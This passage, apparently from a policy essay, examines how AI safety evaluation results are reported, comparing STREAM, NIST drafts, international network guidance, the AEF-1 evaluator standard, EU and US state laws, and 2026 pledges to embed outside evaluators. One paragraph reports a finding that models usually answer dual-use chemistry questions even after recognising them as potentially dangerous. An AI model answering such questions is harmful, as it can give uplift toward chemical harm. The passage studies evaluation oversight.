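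The newer scores need their own supporting detail, including the number of questions. If the test had 100 questions and the two models' results were independent, a gap of nine points would be 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 questions, the same gap would be 2.6 standard errors. A table with both models' answers to each question would allow a more precise comparison.

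Anthropic's report disclosed that its private set of "Bioweapons knowledge questions" had 33 items, which lets readers calculate the uncertainty in a score. If a model answered 26 correctly, or 79%, the exact 95% interval would run from 61% to 91%. But the report showed none of the questions, so readers couldn't tell whether a correct answer meant recalling a fact or planning a difficult step. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. This would do little to spoil the test, and readers would learn more about what 79% means from the example than from a narrower interval.

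The same gaps can appear outside biology. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card omits the number of questions in its hallucination test, though that number is one of STREAM's simplest entries.

### Guidance from NIST and the international network

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, goes further than STREAM by covering the release of results for individual questions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and no final version seems to have followed. The international network of government testing bodies was still citing the draft in July.

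According to the comment from Princeton University, the draft says evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator who reported these results and released transcripts would give outsiders most of what they need to fit a new statistical model and check the scoring, but the word "consider" leaves the decision to the evaluator.

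The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to also include the variation between attempts at the same task. An agent that fails on the same fifth of tasks every time has the same average as one that fails on a different fifth each time, but a user can work around only the first agent's failures. If a table of the 50 runs gave each task a single pass or fail, readers could not tell whether a task produced one harmful run in five or five in five. The researchers also wanted transcript release to count as a precondition for judging an agent's safety, not just as an aid to reproduction.

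NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, opened a draft on uplift studies for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) OpenAI's study of biology experts was an uplift study, a type that STREAM's first version doesn't cover.

The centre at NIST that wrote the draft, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, also works with companies on new tests. One of them, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI reports in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the best of about 30 models were roughly 67% accurate. With one attempt at each question, that gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%. Scale also reports that models usually answer a question even after recognising it as potentially dangerous. To check this, an outsider would need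 a row for each question with the model's risk rating and whether it answered. The rows could leave out the questions, which Scale keeps private.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most useful of these documents for deciding what to keep. Besides the full logs mentioned earlier, the network advises evaluators to save the scorer's own logs, the exact version of the code, and a label for each run showing whether it was for debugging, development or the final test. It also advises them to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why. These records would supply much of the test log described earlier.

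The guidance also says evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, which they haven't looked at during the adjustments. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. This protects well against picking a lucky set-up, but it leaves few questions when the test is small. A developer with 50 tasks would have 10 to 15 left. Even if it ran 15 tasks once each and saw no harmful action, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions would be 18%, well above the 10% limit.

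Nearly all of this advice is about making and keeping records. The guidance says that good records let others judge whether a test was fair, but it doesn't require evaluators to publish them. Its formal scope excludes tests of agents, red-teaming, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. The invented test falls outside that scope both because it tests an agent and because it measures the agent's tendency to do harm.

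In a companion post on publication, ISED says evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations with statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. They should also make clear the formula or code behind a measure, and the prompt and version of any AI scorer. ISED aims to make replication possible "where feasible" but has no general requirement to release outcomes for each task. According to AISI, what evaluators should share remained "an open question" after discussions in the network.

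### AEF-1 and independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluation organisations, has also written a standard for such evaluators. It published the standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the non-profit that chairs the forum. AEF-1's full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations, and much of the standard concerns access and independence.

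SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. In its public reports, it lists the tests it ran, the software, tools and settings it used, the results, and which versions of the model it had access to and for how long. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

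These terms are good for an informed reading, but SecureBio reports only summary statistics, to stop developers from finding out which tasks their models failed and training for them. The concern is legitimate, since developers have the strongest reason to study the details. A table of results by task, with the task labels scrambled differently in each report, would remove most of the risk and still let outsiders see whether failures clustered. It would be less safe for a very small test, where a developer might guess which task was which.

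The table compares what the three sets of practices include. "Report" means the material should appear in the report, and "keep" means the evaluator should record it.

| Material | STREAM | International network | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | report | keep | not listed |
| Interval | report | report | not listed |
| Stopping rule | not listed | not listed | not listed |
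| Set-ups tried | report elicitation methods and some alternatives | keep all, including discarded ones | report the tests run and their settings |
| Outcome for each task | not listed | keep, in the logs | withheld |
| Code | not listed | keep the exact version | report the software used |
| Transcripts | report one example | keep all | not listed |
| Scorer details | report | keep, with the scorer's logs | solutions and scoring details of private tests withheld from developers |
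| Model version | report | keep | report |

An evaluator could follow all three and still not disclose a stopping rule. Their closest provisions concern preregistration. STREAM has an entry for whether the developer preregistered the results that would overturn its conclusion, and the network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, but neither specifies that the plan should include when testing ends.

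In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks the standard can't deal with the influence of future access, since an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

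He gives the example of an invented evaluator whose sister runs the company under test and offers him a well-paid job during the evaluation. It illustrates what the rules might allow and is not evidence that any forum member has behaved this way. The point about access would remain even if the forum closed every gap in its rules on jobs and money. Publishing the data would help, because an evaluator's motives matter less when others can redo the analysis. Motives would still matter for the choice of tasks and the effort put into elicitation, and later analysis of the scores can't fix problems with either.

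### Legal duties to publish, to keep and to show

The laws on frontier AI impose three kinds of duty on developers. A duty to publish serves all readers. A duty to keep records preserves the evidence but gives outsiders no right to see it. A duty to show evidence to a regulator lets only the regulator reanalyse the result, and only if its staff have the time and skill.

| | Publish | Keep | Show a regulator |
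|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | a summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | a detailed description of the evaluations | the full model report, with sample inputs and outputs |
| California's SB 53 | summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | summaries of assessments of risks from internal use |

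The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must send a model report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare scores across model versions and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code also requires the evaluations to be reproducible.

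The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample that small will often miss rare events. If 2 of 50 runs were harmful, five samples would include at least one of them only 19% of the time. If the scorer had missed a single harmful run among the 50, the samples would include it 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with enough of them it could estimate the scorer's error rate. The Code gives the public no such right, so outside researchers can at most make an informed judgement about the results.

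California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main reporting duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute doesn't list run counts, intervals, stopping rules or outcomes by task among the required disclosures. A developer may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

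SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that reported the best of ten set-ups as if it were the only one might break this rule. Proving it would require a record of the other nine, and the law does not expressly require developers to log every test.

The strongest legal wording on replication appeared in New York's RAISE Act. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep the records for five years beyond the model's deployment. That clause would not by itself have given third parties access to the records. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is unconfirmed whether the replication clause survived,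 so the June text is not a reliable source for the current rule.

Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors a role from 2028. An auditor who receives only the developer's summary can check whether the company followed its procedures, but can't redo the statistics or look for scoring errors.

These duties have not yet made developers open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies and questions changed between editions, which may explain part of the fall. The index also covers far more than safety tests, so a developer could score well without publishing a table of its test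 runs.

### Outside evaluators after the September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators could see the run-level records that system cards leave out. On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out terms that would make the evaluators' work credible.

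The evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. Companies should admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. These disagreements would show readers who can't see the data where a result depends on the analysis. The evaluators should also be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They could apparently do all this in a written report, without releasing any data.

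Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document whose steps included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the steps are voluntary and that there are no uniform rules for the evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to conclude much from results outside the specific settings of a test. Access to every transcript wouldn't solve that problem, but it would show what the settings were.

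In the first weeks, a dispute arose over how freely employees could talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors.

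Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist. The Hugging Face reviewers first received an incomplete set of transcripts, and evaluators may never learn of such a gap if employees are afraid to speak.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors that followed through on its pledge, with the limits on access and publication described earlier. Anthropic chose Accenture, which was already its business partner. This seems to conflict with the forum's condition on other significant business, unless Accenture's other business with Anthropic is too small to count.
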